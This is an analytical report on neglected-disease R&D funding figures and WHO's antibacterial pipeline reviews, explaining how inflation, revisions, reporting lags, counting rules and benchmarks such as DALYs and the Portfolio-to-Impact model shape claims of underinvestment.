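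The split between early and late research may be more worrying than the overall total. Spending on human trials and studies of newly approved products fell from $1,603 million in 2018 to $1,070 million in 2023. Meanwhile, more products needed such trials. Policy Cures Research's *2023 Neglected Disease G-FINDER report executive summary* (2024) counted 55% more candidates than in 2015, and the share in human trials had grown from 40% to 56%. PATH describes the result as a "valley of death", in which promising products stall for lack of money. The figures fit that description but do not prove it, because 2018 was an exceptional year for company trials and some of those trials have since finished.

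### Why figures from different editions do not match

In early 2020, DNDi, a non-profit drug developer, reported from the then-latest G-FINDER edition that funders had spent a record $4 billion in 2018. That is about $4.8 billion in 2023 dollars, so spending had fallen by more than 13% by 2023, when it was $4.17 billion. Comparing the two published totals directly would wrongly suggest growth of about 4%, because the editions use different years' prices.

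Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* says that spending has declined since 2021 but remains above its pre-pandemic level. If the comparison is with 2018, that is true only before adjusting for inflation.

Policy Cures Research's *2022 G-FINDER Neglected Disease report* (2023) covers spending in 2021, in 2021 dollars. A careless reader could mistake its total for spending in 2022 or 2023. Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026), which takes its figures from the G-FINDER data website, gives every year's spending in 2024 dollars, including 2007's.

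Even comparisons between neighbouring years can mislead. Impact Global Health's report gives company spending of $619 million for 2023, and Swissinfo took a figure of $623 million for 2024 from the data website. If the second figure is in 2024 dollars, inflation of just 0.7% would turn the $4 million increase into a real decrease, and prices in most countries rose by more than that.

Revisions also change which years appear good or bad. Policy Cures Research originally reported a fall of $44 million for 2021. By that count, 2024 would be the fourth fall in a row, whereas PATH calls it the third. TB Alliance put the 2022 fall at 10%, but the $350 million fall given in the following edition works out at about 8%. Late data from funders could explain both differences, though neither source says so.

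Copying one number from each year's report will almost always produce a false trend. The remedy is to download the whole series from the data website on a single day and state the download date and price year on any chart.

### Separating a real shift from random variation

Every year Impact Global Health explains why spending in some areas rose, and sometimes it explains a year later why the same spending fell. It admits that it may be inventing reasons for random variation, such as in when trials start or finish. Looking only at long trends would avoid this, but a new shift would then go unnoticed for years.

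In the report on 2023 it therefore tried a statistical method called ARIMA, short for "autoregressive integrated moving average". An ARIMA model predicts the next number in a series from the earlier numbers alone. "Integrated" means that the model can work with changes from year to year instead of totals. "Autoregressive" means that it uses past values, and "moving average" that it uses the errors in its own past forecasts. With one term of each kind, the calculation is:

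forecast change = *c* + *a* × last year's change + *b* × last year's forecast error

The constants *c*, *a* and *b* are the values that best fit past spending. Suppose they are $10 million, 0.5 and 0.2. If spending rose by $60 million last year, $30 million more than forecast, the model predicts a rise of 10 + (0.5 × 60) + (0.2 × 30) = $46 million this year. The further the actual rise is from $46 million, relative to the usual size of the model's errors, the more surprising it is.

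The model contains no information about Japan's payment cycle, failed trials or anything else outside the series, so it is a useful check on people's explanations for changes in spending. For the overall total, it fitted past spending closely and predicted a small rise in 2023, followed by further rises in 2024 and 2025. Spending fell slightly in 2023, and Impact Global Health concluded that the fall might be a bigger departure from the trend than the rest of its report suggested.

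Vaccine spending was harder to predict than the total because it depends on fewer separate decisions, so less of their random variation cancels out. Spending on a single disease should be less predictable still. The model predicted that vaccine spending would keep falling, but it rose slightly. Impact Global Health took the rise as a sign of a real break from the trend that would probably last.

That conclusion is too generous. According to Impact Global Health, the small rise came partly from companies that had just joined the survey, and a model of recorded spending can't be used to separate new participants from new money. It would have been better to remove the new participants before running the model. The growth in tuberculosis vaccine funding was real, but it was already obvious from the grants for M72.

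The survey has also produced only 17 yearly totals up to 2023, which is very few for this kind of model, so a close fit to them proves little. New data provide a better test, but the model predicted a rise for 2024 and PATH reports a fall. One wrong forecast can't show whether funding has entered a decline unlike anything in the earlier data or the model just isn't very good.

### How late the figures arrive

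Impact Global Health published its report on 2023 spending on 30 January 2025, 13 months after the year ended. It posted the 2024 data on its website on 24 November 2025, nearly 11 months after the year ended. On the same schedule, the 2025 figures would appear in about November 2026. People who use a copy of the data may have to wait longer. Our World in Data, for example, last updated its copy in June 2026 and expects the next update in June 2027.

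This delay matters because US policy changed sharply in 2025, and the figures for 2023 and 2024 cannot reflect that. Devpolicy describes a near-complete withdrawal of US government support that hit the non-profit developers of medicines for poor countries. GHTC's *A year in review* adds that the government cancelled many research awards, wound down work on mRNA vaccines and introduced new rules for grants to foreign institutions.

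The first year of data after the cuts may also understate them. Participants report by financial year. The US government's 2025 financial year began in October 2024, several months before the policy changed, so the 2025 figure will mix spending from before and after. The first full year under the new policy is 2026, and its figures will come out in late 2027 if the schedule holds.

The older figures still show which cuts would matter most for the total. Subtracting other agencies' spending from the US government's $1,968 million in 2023 leaves at most about $66 million for USAID, the foreign aid agency. Losing all of it would reduce the world total by less than 2%, but could be disastrous for a developer that depended on it. NIH spent almost 28 times as much, so the 2025 total will depend far more on what happened to NIH's grants.

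Impact Global Health tries to shorten the delay by looking at early data from funders and announcements of future grants. Based on preliminary NIH records, for instance, the agency's histoplasmosis funding seemed likely to fall from $3.7 million in 2023 to about $2.8 million in 2024. The Gates Foundation had promised $844 million to its own research institute and, more than a year later, had paid only about $133 million, so tuberculosis vaccine spending was likely to rise further. Forecasts based on announcements are optimistic, however, because funders publicize new commitments but rarely their decisions to stop funding.

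## How WHO reviews the antibacterial pipeline and what the reviews have found

WHO's antibacterial reviews come closer than G-FINDER's spending figures to showing whether research is producing anything useful. The latest review appears to be the one published on 2 October 2025. By November, WHO had added an interactive dashboard and a downloadable spreadsheet, according to AMR.Solutions (2025), a newsletter by a member of WHO's expert group. Both draw on the same review, so the most recent information is now nearly 20 months old.

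### Which candidates count

The review describes the pipeline as of 15 February 2025. A product counted if it was in human trials or awaiting a regulator's decision, contained at least one new active substance and had not been approved for human use anywhere. It also had to be a possible treatment for serious infections with a bacterium on WHO's priority list, revised in 2024. WHO also counted possible treatments for two bacteria that are not on the list: *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea, and *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers.

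WHO removes a drug from its worldwide pipeline as soon as one country approves it, which has odd effects. Japan approved the antibiotic tebipenem for children in 2009, so WHO does not count it as a candidate. Yet its developer planned a phase 3 trial with about 2,650 adults, which could lead to it becoming the first oral drug of its type for complicated urinary infections in the United States. Another antibiotic, nafithromycin, left the pipeline when India approved it in February 2025, although doctors elsewhere still could not prescribe it.

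The cut-off date also affects the count. The 2025 review counts gepotidacin, an oral antibiotic for urinary infections, as a candidate, but the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it by 25 March, six months before WHO published its total.

Most of the candidates in WHO's tables have a trial registration number, usually from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Two of the antibiotics, murepavadin and TXA709, have no registered trial, so a search of registries alone would miss them. Companies, trade associations and research funders also help WHO find candidates, and two of its advisers supplied data from Russia and Japan. WHO does not credit anyone with supplying similar data from China, where the developers of seven of the 97 candidates were based in 2023. If Chinese products are harder to find, WHO's total may be too low.

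### Sorting the candidates and judging what they kill

WHO calls a candidate traditional if it is a small molecule that kills bacteria directly or stops them growing, as penicillin does. Non-traditional candidates include phages, which are viruses that destroy particular bacteria, and antibodies, which attach to a bacterium or its toxins. They also include microbiome agents, which restore the harmless gut bacteria that limit the growth of *C. difficile*. The 2025 pipeline has 50 traditional and 40 non-traditional candidates. Phages are the most common non-traditional type.

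For each traditional candidate against priority pathogens other than tuberculosis, WHO records whether it is active, possibly active, inactive or untested against several groups of bacteria. The critical group, which WHO considers most urgent, contains:

- *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists carbapenems, a class of antibiotics that hospitals use for severe infections
- *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and related bacteria that resist carbapenems or newer cephalosporins, another important class
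- tuberculosis bacteria that resist rifampicin, one of the main tuberculosis drugs

WHO also notes whether the evidence comes from laboratory or animal experiments and whether it has passed peer review. A rating of "possibly active" often means only that the developer hasn't published enough data. For 14 of the 27 traditional candidates against priority pathogens other than tuberculosis, WHO could not properly assess activity against at least one pathogen. WHO repeatedly asks developers to publish their data.

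An advisory group of 21 outside experts discussed these judgements with WHO staff in January 2025. Experts in this field have often worked for its companies, and WHO excluded eight members from discussions about products from organisations they had ties to. The head of TB Alliance declared no conflict of interest and participated fully, although TB Alliance is a developer of seven of the 18 traditional tuberculosis candidates. Five of those seven met none of the innovation criteria, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

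### The four innovation criteria

Bacteria show cross-resistance when a change that protects them from one drug also protects them from another. Penicillins and cephalosporins, for instance, both contain a β-lactam ring, and some bacteria make enzymes that break it. Bacteria that acquired such an enzyme while doctors were using an old drug may therefore resist a new drug before any patient has taken it.

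WHO's main criterion is that a candidate has no known cross-resistance with existing antibiotics. To show this, a developer tests the candidate on a varied collection of resistant bacteria in the laboratory and checks that it also works against resistant infections in animals. The other three criteria are indirect signs that cross-resistance is unlikely:

- **New chemical class:** the molecule has a core structure that existing antibiotics lack.
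- **New target:** it binds to a site in the bacterium that existing antibiotics don't use.
- **New mode of action:** it harms the bacterium in a new way.

WHO relies on these three criteria when data on cross-resistance are scarce or unpublished, or when the candidate is the first of its kind. Once good data exist, WHO uses the three only to help explain the data. WHO applies its innovation criteria only to traditional candidates, so it has not graded the 40 non-traditional products among the 90 for innovation.

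Even the main criterion, no known cross-resistance, takes judgement to apply. Zoliflodacin, an oral drug for gonorrhoea, was in phase 3 at the cut-off date. WHO credits it with a new class and a new mode of action but not a new target, presumably because older antibiotics such as ciprofloxacin act on the same enzyme. In the laboratory, gonorrhoea bacteria exposed to ciprofloxacin can acquire a mutation that also makes them less sensitive to zoliflodacin. WHO mentions this in a footnote but still credits the drug with no known cross-resistance.

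### One candidate's assessment

BWC0977, an antibiotic from Bugworks Research, is an example of how the assessment works. It counted as a candidate because it was in a registered phase 1 trial, no country had approved it, and its developer was testing it for use by mouth and by injection. It is a small molecule that acts directly on bacteria, so WHO classed it as traditional and applied the innovation criteria.

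WHO judged BWC0977 active against *A. baumannii* and against both kinds of resistant *E. coli* and related bacteria. It judged the drug only possibly active against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of lung infections in hospitals, and against the lower-priority bacteria. WHO cautions in a footnote that only the animal experiment with *E. coli* used a strain that was harder to stop than most.

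On innovation, WHO credited BWC0977 with a new class, a new mode of action and no known cross-resistance, but left open whether it has a new target. No data exist on whether it works against bacteria that resist moxifloxacin, an older antibiotic that acts on the same family of enzymes. Cross-resistance would probably be most likely in those bacteria, so "no known cross-resistance" means only that none has been found.

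The previous edition, WHO's *2023 Antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2024), had found too little public data to assess thoroughly how innovative the drug was. In its table, WHO later gave the drug credit for its developer's claims about cross-resistance because new data had been published, although the drug had not changed. One of WHO's advisers sat on Bugworks' scientific advisory board, so WHO excluded him from discussions of the company's products.

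### Seven reviews compared

The reviews do not all report the same totals. The longest comparable series covers candidates against priority pathogens, excluding those for tuberculosis or *C. difficile*. WHO published the first six figures together in the 2023 edition, and the seventh is in the tables of the 2025 edition.

| Data up to | Candidates against priority pathogens | Traditional | Non-traditional | Whole clinical pipeline |
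|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 43 | 34 | 9 | – |
| July 2018 | 38 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 42 | – | – | – |
| November 2021 | 49 | – | – | 80 |
| December 2023 | 62 | 32 | 30 | 97 |
| February 2025 | 54 | 27 | 27 | 90 |

A dash means no comparable figure is available. The exact cut-off dates come from the individual editions, WHO's *Antibacterial products in clinical development for priority pathogens* (2017) and its 2018 and 2022 successors.

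The growth between 2017 and 2023 came entirely from non-traditional products, whose number more than tripled. The number of traditional antibiotics fell slightly over those years and then by another five by 2025, leaving seven fewer than in 2017. Someone who saw only the totals of 43 and 54 would wrongly conclude that the number of antibiotics in development had risen since 2017.

Some of the growth may also come from a more thorough search. The whole pipeline grew from 80 to 97 products between the 2021 and 2023 reviews, as 25 entered and eight left. But WHO's new entrants included products that the 2021 review had missed, as well as abandoned products that a developer had revived. WHO also merged two programmes involving xeruborbactam into one, which lowered the total without anyone stopping work.

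Counts for the critical group are especially hard to compare over time because WHO changed the group in 2024. It moved carbapenem-resistant *P. aeruginosa* to the high-priority group and added rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis to the critical group. Murepavadin, which works only against *P. aeruginosa*, therefore stopped counting as a candidate against a critical pathogen.

### Why the total fell from 97 to 90

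Besides the four approvals and ten withdrawals, WHO reports that five products entered human trials between the two reviews. That would leave 88 candidates, not 90. Separating the two types shows where the difference lies:

| | Traditional | Non-traditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 review | 57 | 40 | 97 |
| New entrants | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| Approved | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Withdrawn | −3 | −7 | −10 |
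| Reclassified | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Unexplained | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 2025 review | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The two reclassified products, dovramilast and alpibectir, are both for tuberculosis. Dovramilast acts on the patient's immune response, and alpibectir strengthens an older tuberculosis drug. In 2023 WHO counted all 19 tuberculosis candidates as traditional. By the 2025 review one more had joined the pipeline and none had left, but that review lists 18 as traditional and two as non-traditional. Reclassifying them is reasonable, but it accounts for two of the seven traditional candidates that seem to have disappeared.

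The two unexplained products are non-traditional. WHO may have added two without listing them as new, or two of the withdrawn products may not have been among the 97. WHO's figures for withdrawals at each stage also add up to 11 instead of ten. These errors are small, but two products is a large share of a net change of only seven.

The totals of 97 and 90 each included 40 non-traditional products, but CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* described the change as a fall in the number of antibiotics.

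The drop in new entrants is more worrying than the drop in the total. About 12 products a year entered the pipeline between the 2021 and 2023 reviews, and fewer than five a year afterwards. The earlier rate is probably too high because it includes products that WHO had previously missed. Still, only one new traditional antibiotic entered human trials against a priority pathogen in more than 13 months, and it was for tuberculosis.

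### Fifteen innovative candidates or eleven

WHO announced in its press release that only 15 of the 90 products qualified as innovative. But AMR Insights' *Antibacterial products in clinical development for bacterial priority pathogens* (2025), which summarises the text of WHO's dashboard, says that only 11 antibiotics met at least one innovation criterion. Both figures describe the same 27 traditional candidates, those against priority pathogens other than tuberculosis. WHO's table sorts them like this:

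| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| No known cross-resistance | 5 |
| Cross-resistance unclear, but a new class, target or mode of action | 6 |
| Cross-resistance unclear and no other criterion met | 4 |
| No criterion met, with cross-resistance known or expected | 12 |

The dashboard's count of 11 covers the candidates in the first two rows, and the press release's count of 15 also includes the third row. The 2025 report's key messages say that all ten candidates with unclear cross-resistance meet at least one other criterion, but the report later says that only six do, which matches its table.

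The four extra candidates are an odd group to call innovative. WHO had too little evidence to decide whether one of them, the synthetic polymer Recce 327, met any of the four criteria, or to confirm that it was active against any pathogen. Another, Roche's zosurabalpin, probably deserves more credit, because WHO left all four criteria undecided while citing a paper in *Nature* that presents the drug as part of a new antibiotic class. The sensible conclusion is that five candidates have met the main criterion, 11 have met at least one, and 15 have not failed the main one.

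"15 of 90" is also the wrong fraction, because WHO assessed the other 63 products separately or not at all. Nine tuberculosis candidates and four for *C. difficile* meet at least one criterion too. Adding them to the 11 gives 24 of the 50 traditional candidates, or nearly half, which sounds far better than one in six. (The figure of 11 appears in WHO's report with another meaning as well: the five candidates in the first row plus six for tuberculosis that have no known cross-resistance.)

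WHO's claim in its press release that only five of the antibacterials are effective against at least one critical bacterium is also misleading. The five are those among the 11 innovative candidates that work against a critical pathogen other than tuberculosis. WHO's table marks 16 of the 27 candidates as active against such a pathogen and another five as possibly active, which matches the 21 in the dashboard text. The tuberculosis candidates would all add to that total. Most of the candidates that could treat the most dangerous infections are not ones WHO classes as innovative.

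Reassessment can change these numbers even when the pipeline stays the same. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of innovative candidates fell from 12 to 11, although all 12 were still in development. The count fell because WHO no longer credited xeruborbactam with being a new chemical class. The number of innovative candidates that were also active against a critical pathogen rose from four to five. Xeruborbactam left that group, but WHO added BWC0977 and another drug, zifanocycline, because it now considered the evidence for them strong enough. Someone who saw only the totals could mistake these reassessments for a small loss of innovation and a small gain against critical pathogens.

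### Before human trials

WHO's first preclinical review was meant to gauge how researchers had responded to the original priority list, according to Gigante (2024), which analyses several of the reviews. The number of programmes has stayed between 217 and 252 in all five reviews. The latest review found 232, run by 148 groups. Of these groups, 118 were companies, and 73 of those had fewer than ten employees. About 94% of products come from high-income countries, according to AMR Insights' *Antibacterial products in preclinical development for bacterial priority pathogens* (2025).

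The total has stayed steady, but turnover is rapid. About 145 of the roughly 250 programmes in the 2019 review never appeared again. In the latest review, WHO dropped 46 of the previous 141 developers because it could not verify their programmes. The number of developers still rose to 148, so at least 53 were new to the list. WHO takes the turnover as a sign that the field is fragile. That is plausible because most developers are so small, but some of those it dropped may still be active.

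Developers report which stage their programmes have reached, and 52 programmes were in the last preclinical stage, the tests that regulators require before human trials. Of these, 34 were already in that stage at the previous review. Only five of the programmes in that stage at the previous review had since started human trials, and eight belonged to companies that had closed or left the field. The stage usually takes more than a year, so the 34 have not necessarily stalled. The next review will give better evidence of whether they have.

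There is little evidence that the priority list changed what researchers work on. WHO thinks the many programmes aimed only at *P. aeruginosa* probably exist because the 2017 list put it in the critical group. But the number of these programmes rose only from about 18 in 2019 to 22 in the latest review. Their share of all single-pathogen programmes grew faster, from 18% to 29%, because the total fell from 100 to 75.

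### What a raw count hides

**Stage.** Of the 90 clinical candidates, 73 were in phase 1 or 2, and many of those will fail. Only 14 had reached phase 3 (or a combined phase 2/3 trial), and three were with regulators. A raw count gives ridinilazole, a drug for *C. difficile*, the same weight as a drug that is about to reach patients. Ridinilazole is listed under phase 3 and meets all four innovation criteria, but its phase 3 trial had a negative result. Its developer ended a study in adolescents and wanted to continue only with a partner.

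Some of the candidates WHO counts overlap. Four of the six tuberculosis drugs with no known cross-resistance act on the same enzyme, DprE1. WHO counts each as having a new target because no approved drug acts on that enzyme, but if tuberculosis bacteria evolved a way to protect it, all four drugs might fail together. Combinations can also inflate the count. Nacubactam, which blocks the enzymes that destroy β-lactam antibiotics, appears twice because its developer is testing it with two different partners in the same trial. One phage product also appears twice in WHO's table of trials, which seems to be why WHO reports six phage candidates against *P. aeruginosa* when the table names only five.

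Patients can take tablets at home, whereas an infusion usually means a hospital stay or a daily visit. According to WHO's table, developers are testing oral forms of nine of the 27 candidates against priority pathogens other than tuberculosis, but only three of the 16 with confirmed activity against a critical-priority pathogen. WHO's own figure for oral products, 31 out of 91 "excluding TB agents", is unusable because the entire pipeline has only 90 products, 20 of them for tuberculosis.

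Developers who want to sell a drug in the European Union normally agree a plan with its medicines regulator for testing the drug in children. Six of the 13 antibiotics in phase 2 or later had such a plan, but a plan doesn't mean research is under way. The regulator approved one for funobactam in 2023, and by the cut-off date of the 2025 review nobody had registered a trial of it in children.

Between July 2017 and February 2025, regulators approved 17 new products against priority pathogens. For five of them, WHO lists approval only in India, Japan, China or Russia. The United States approved plazomicin in 2018, but the company selling it withdrew its European Union application in 2020, when the drug was already scarce worldwide. ContagionLive's *WHO analysis highlights antibacterial pipeline challenges and progress* quotes a warning that antibacterials are not reaching patients "in countries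 of all income levels". WHO's reviews record where a drug is approved but not how many people receive it, so they cannot show how large this problem is.

### Do the criteria undervalue better versions of old drugs?

A new version of an old antibiotic can save lives without meeting WHO's criteria for innovation. Sulbactam-durlobactam, which the United States approved in 2023, meets none of the four criteria, and both of its ingredients belong to known classes. It treats pneumonia caused by carbapenem-resistant *A. baumannii*, an infection that kills roughly 40% to 60% of patients. WHO reports that in the main trial, 12 of the 63 patients who received it died within 28 days (19%), compared with 20 of the 62 who received the older drug colistin (32%). Among patients checked for kidney damage, none of the 91 on the new drug had it, compared with eight of the 86 on colistin.

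With so few patients, chance could explain the difference in deaths, and the trial was designed to show only that the new drug was no worse. But avoiding colistin's harm to the kidneys is an important benefit. Cefiderocol, the only other drug approved since 2017 that works against this bacterium, also meets none of the criteria. Ridinilazole met all of them but failed its trial. If funders had chosen products by WHO's criteria alone, they would have rejected the two drugs that help against one of the worst hospital infections and backed one that did not work well enough.

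WHO replies that the real test of innovation is a significant extra benefit to patients, which nobody can judge until the trials are complete. Until then, its criteria estimate whether resistance to older drugs will carry over to a new one. WHO does not claim that the criteria measure usefulness, and it accepts that a drug that fails them may still be safer, easier to take or more effective for some patients.

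The reply is convincing on the method. A drug from an old class may work well today, but bacteria have had decades to develop defences against that class, and some of those defences may already be common in hospitals. A pipeline of improved old drugs could look healthy until a single resistance mechanism defeated several of them at once, so WHO has good reason to track that risk separately.

If "innovative" is the headline, readers will assume the other candidates are worthless. WHO's own summary encourages this by describing a "dual crisis" of scarcity and lack of innovation without saying how many of the less novel drugs would be useful. The AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibacterials in phases 2 and 3, uses a broader test. According to AMR.Solutions, the fund prioritizes treatments that reduce deaths and are novel, clearly more useful than existing ones, or both. WHO could also report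 usefulness, in a separate column left blank until a candidate has trial results.

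## From figures to a claim of underinvestment

A claim of underinvestment needs a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can matter more than the spending figure. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, which was more than $4 billion short of one benchmark and perhaps a few hundred million short of another.

### Agreed targets

The larger shortfall is measured against the United Nations target of $5 billion a year for tuberculosis research. Spending in 2023 was 16% of that. The target for this one disease is larger than the total G-FINDER recorded for all neglected diseases that year.

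Governments have accepted the target, so campaigners can hold them to it. But TB Alliance, which cites the target in its appeal for more money, does not explain where the $5 billion came from. The 16% is some evidence of need if economists added up the cost of the trials that tuberculosis needs, but if diplomats settled on a round number, it shows only how far spending is from a promise. To be comparable, the target and the spending total must also cover the same research. G-FINDER leaves out studies of how to run health programmes, for example, so if the target includes them, part of the gap comes from a difference in definitions.

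Official targets can have weak foundations. A WHO expert group once argued that the world should spend $6 billion a year on developing products for neglected diseases. According to *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young, Bekele and colleagues, 2020), the group got this figure by doubling the $3 billion that the public sector in low- and middle-income countries had spent on health research in 2005. It had not worked out which products were missing or what they would cost. Young and colleagues later did, and their estimate of $4.5 billion to $5.8 billion a year was not far from the group's figure only by luck.

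### Share of national income

Another benchmark compares what governments give with their countries' national income. At the US government's rate of $7.07 per $100,000, the UK government would have given about $238 million in 2023 instead of $88 million.

Comparing governments' spending is a reasonable way to decide who should pay more, but it cannot show whether the total is adequate. If every government halved its spending, the US would still be well ahead of the UK. The comparison also leaves out private money, so grants from the charity Wellcome don't count towards the UK's figure.

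### Disease burden

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost. Statisticians calculate a disease's burden by adding the years people lose by dying early to the severity-weighted years they live with the illness. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 counts as two. Dividing research spending by DALYs shows how much funders spend on each disease relative to the harm it does.

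Young and colleagues note that funding for neglected diseases matches their burden poorly. About 450 million people had hookworm in 2016, and research on new products for it received $3.87 million, less than one cent per infected person. Counting infections exaggerates the neglect if many of them are mild, so DALYs are a better measure.

Spending the same amount per DALY on every disease would be a poor rule because some scientific problems are much harder than others. Using averages from past projects, Young and colleagues estimate that developing a new drug of a familiar type costs about $130 million per success, including the cost of failures. The figure for an HIV vaccine is about $5.5 billion. If two diseases cause equal harm, but one needs such a drug and the other needs a vaccine as difficult as the one for HIV, giving each $130 million would cover the expected cost of the drug but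 only about a fortieth of the expected cost of the vaccine.

Trials can be expensive even when a disease is rare, so a rare disease could receive exactly its share of funding per DALY and still never have enough for one large trial. Where people die because they cannot get an existing medicine, the money may do more good if it is spent on delivering that medicine. Low spending per DALY is a good reason to look more closely at a disease, but it doesn't show that the disease needs more research.

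### The cost of the missing products

The most direct approach is to list the products that patients need and estimate what it would cost to develop them. *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) describes a spreadsheet for doing this, the Portfolio-to-Impact model. TDR, a WHO-hosted research programme on tropical diseases, built it to work out what a new international research fund could achieve.

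The model sorts products into types, such as simple vaccines or repurposed drugs, and gives each type an average cost, duration and success rate for every phase of development. The success rates and durations come mainly from records of more than 25,000 past candidates, and the costs from an industry handbook that TDR checked in interviews with developers and funders. The model multiplies the number of candidates entering a phase by the cost per candidate to get the cost of that phase, and by the success rate to find how many go on to the next.

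Here is a made-up portfolio of 20 drugs of a familiar type, all about to start preclinical work, with the costs and success rates that Young and colleagues used:

| Phase | Candidates entering | Cost per candidate | Cost of the phase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 20 | $5.0 million | $100.0 million | 65% |
| Phase 1 | 13 | $2.2 million | $28.6 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 7.8 | $5.8 million | $45.2 million | 39% |
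| Phase 3 | 3.04 | $32.8 million | $99.8 million | 69% |
| Total | 2.1 finished drugs | | $273.6 million | |

The portfolio would on average produce 2.1 drugs for about $130 million each. Fractional figures, such as 7.8 drugs in phase 2, are averages over many similar portfolios. Terry and colleagues warn against using the model to predict what will happen to a particular product.

The cost estimates are also low, because the model leaves out basic research, manufacturing and registration and assumes that developers work efficiently in existing facilities. Young and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that a new drug costs the commercial industry $2.6 billion, although $1.2 billion of that is the return investors forgo while they wait.

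Young and colleagues adapted the model and applied it to 538 neglected-disease candidates in development in August 2017. They estimated that developing every candidate until it failed or launched would cost about $16.3 billion and lead to about 128 launches. Of these, 73 would be diagnostic tests and only two complex vaccines. According to the model, highly effective vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria were unlikely.

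They then costed 18 products that an expert commission had called important but that the pipeline would probably not deliver, including those three vaccines and new drugs for 12 tropical diseases. These would cost another $13.6 billion to $21.8 billion, depending on their difficulty. Together, the existing candidates and the missing products would need $4.5 billion to $5.8 billion a year over the first five years. The world was spending about $3 billion a year, so Young and colleagues estimated an annual gap of at least $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

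The gap comes entirely from the missing products. The existing candidates needed about $2.5 billion a year, less than the $3 billion the world was already spending. But that $3 billion also had to pay for basic research, which the model leaves out, so the true gap was probably larger.

The size of the gap depends heavily on a few assumptions about vaccines. The three missing vaccines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria account for $10.6 billion of the extra cost, because such vaccines have only a 5% chance of passing phase 2 and a 40% chance of passing phase 3 in the model. The Gates Foundation supplied these rates, each based on only about 10 to 25 past results. With the rates for other complex vaccines (22% and 64%), developing an HIV vaccine from scratch would cost about $1.1 billion per expected success instead of $5.5 billion.

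Even $5.5 billion would not guarantee a vaccine. It would pay for 244 candidates, each with a 0.41% chance of getting through all four phases, so one would succeed on average. If their chances are independent, there is a 37% chance that all 244 fail. That chance is higher if the candidates share a weakness, as vaccines based on the same idea about immunity might.

At the other extreme, the model uses a success rate of 100% for some diagnostic tests once they have passed the early stages. Young and colleagues admit that this may be too optimistic, and diagnostics make up most of the expected launches. When they raised and lowered all the costs and success rates by 10%, the number of launches ranged from 89 to 160. That range is too narrow if some of the success rates are wrong by a factor of two or more.

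The benchmark also changes over time. *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases* (Bandara, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise two years later with a longer list of diseases. It found 16 missing products, which would cost $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion. The extra cost had fallen by about $8 billion. Such estimates should therefore be cited with their dates, as spending figures are.

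The model's estimate for tuberculosis is far below the United Nations target. Young and colleagues put the cost of the existing tuberculosis candidates at $2.6 billion, a vaccine at $3.8 billion and an innovative drug at $0.5 billion, for a total of about $6.9 billion over 10 to 12 years. If three-quarters of that fell in the first five years, as it does for the whole pipeline, tuberculosis would need about $1 billion a year at 2017 prices, or a fifth of the target.

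Part of the difference must come from what the model leaves out, and the world may well want more than one new vaccine and one innovative drug. Still, 2023 spending on tuberculosis research was 16% of the need by one benchmark and well over half by the other. Both suggest underinvestment, but an advocate who quotes only the 16% makes a much stronger claim than the costing supports.

### Return on research

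The estimate that neglected-disease research returns $405 per dollar depends heavily on the value assigned to a year of healthy life. According to Policy Cures Research's *The Impact of Global Health R&D*, new products would avert 2.83 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), for a net benefit of $49.7 trillion, or about $17,600 per DALY.

A dollar value for a year of life usually comes from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Most of the research on this comes from rich countries, so economists scale the value down for poorer ones. The result depends heavily on how steeply they scale it, which they usually measure with the income elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.2, preventing a death in a country with a twentieth of US income is worth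 a thirty-sixth of the US value. At 1.5, it is worth about a ninetieth.

Terry and colleagues value a DALY at $500 in their model. The figure comes from a body that finances vaccines and thinks the true value is probably much higher. At $500 per DALY, the return of $405 would fall to about $12 with no change in the predicted health benefits.

ITEdgeNews' *Policy Cures Research release new data on the impact of global health* reports that the research had already returned $112 per dollar when the estimate came out in 2024. The rest of the estimated return is a forecast that depends on 182 new products, so $112 is the safer figure to quote, though it relies on the same way of valuing life.

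Christen, Audibert and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the impact of global research and development investment*, studied Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit developer that received $2.3 billion between 2000 and 2023. They avoided forecasts by counting only the benefits of drugs that people had used by then. The $2.3 billion also paid for drug projects that failed. They estimated that the developer's drugs had averted 1.6 million deaths and 87 million DALYs, and that the benefits were 13 times the costs. When they raised the income elasticity from 1.2 to 1.5, the ratio fell to 3.8.

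The ratios of 13 and 405 have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that the true return is nearer 13. Christen and colleagues divide by the cost of developing the drugs and delivering them to patients. The yearly delivery costs in their table add up to $18.8 billion, so research was about a tenth of the total cost. The $785 million given for delivery in their summary is the average for one year. Subtracting the delivery costs from the benefits and dividing by the research money alone gives about $98 per dollar, before any discounting for time. That is close to the $112 for neglected diseases as a whole, which also appears to be a return per research dollar.

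Christen and colleagues' estimate gives the developer full credit for drugs that companies and universities helped to create, and one of the authors works for the developer. They also chose an organisation that had produced widely used drugs, which makes a high return more likely.

Either ratio is high by the standards of the field. Disease Control Priorities, a reference work on health spending in poorer countries, found that most published ratios for health programmes were between 1 and 10, and only one was below 1. The book suggests that unfavourable results tend to go unpublished, so published ratios probably overstate the returns on health spending in general.

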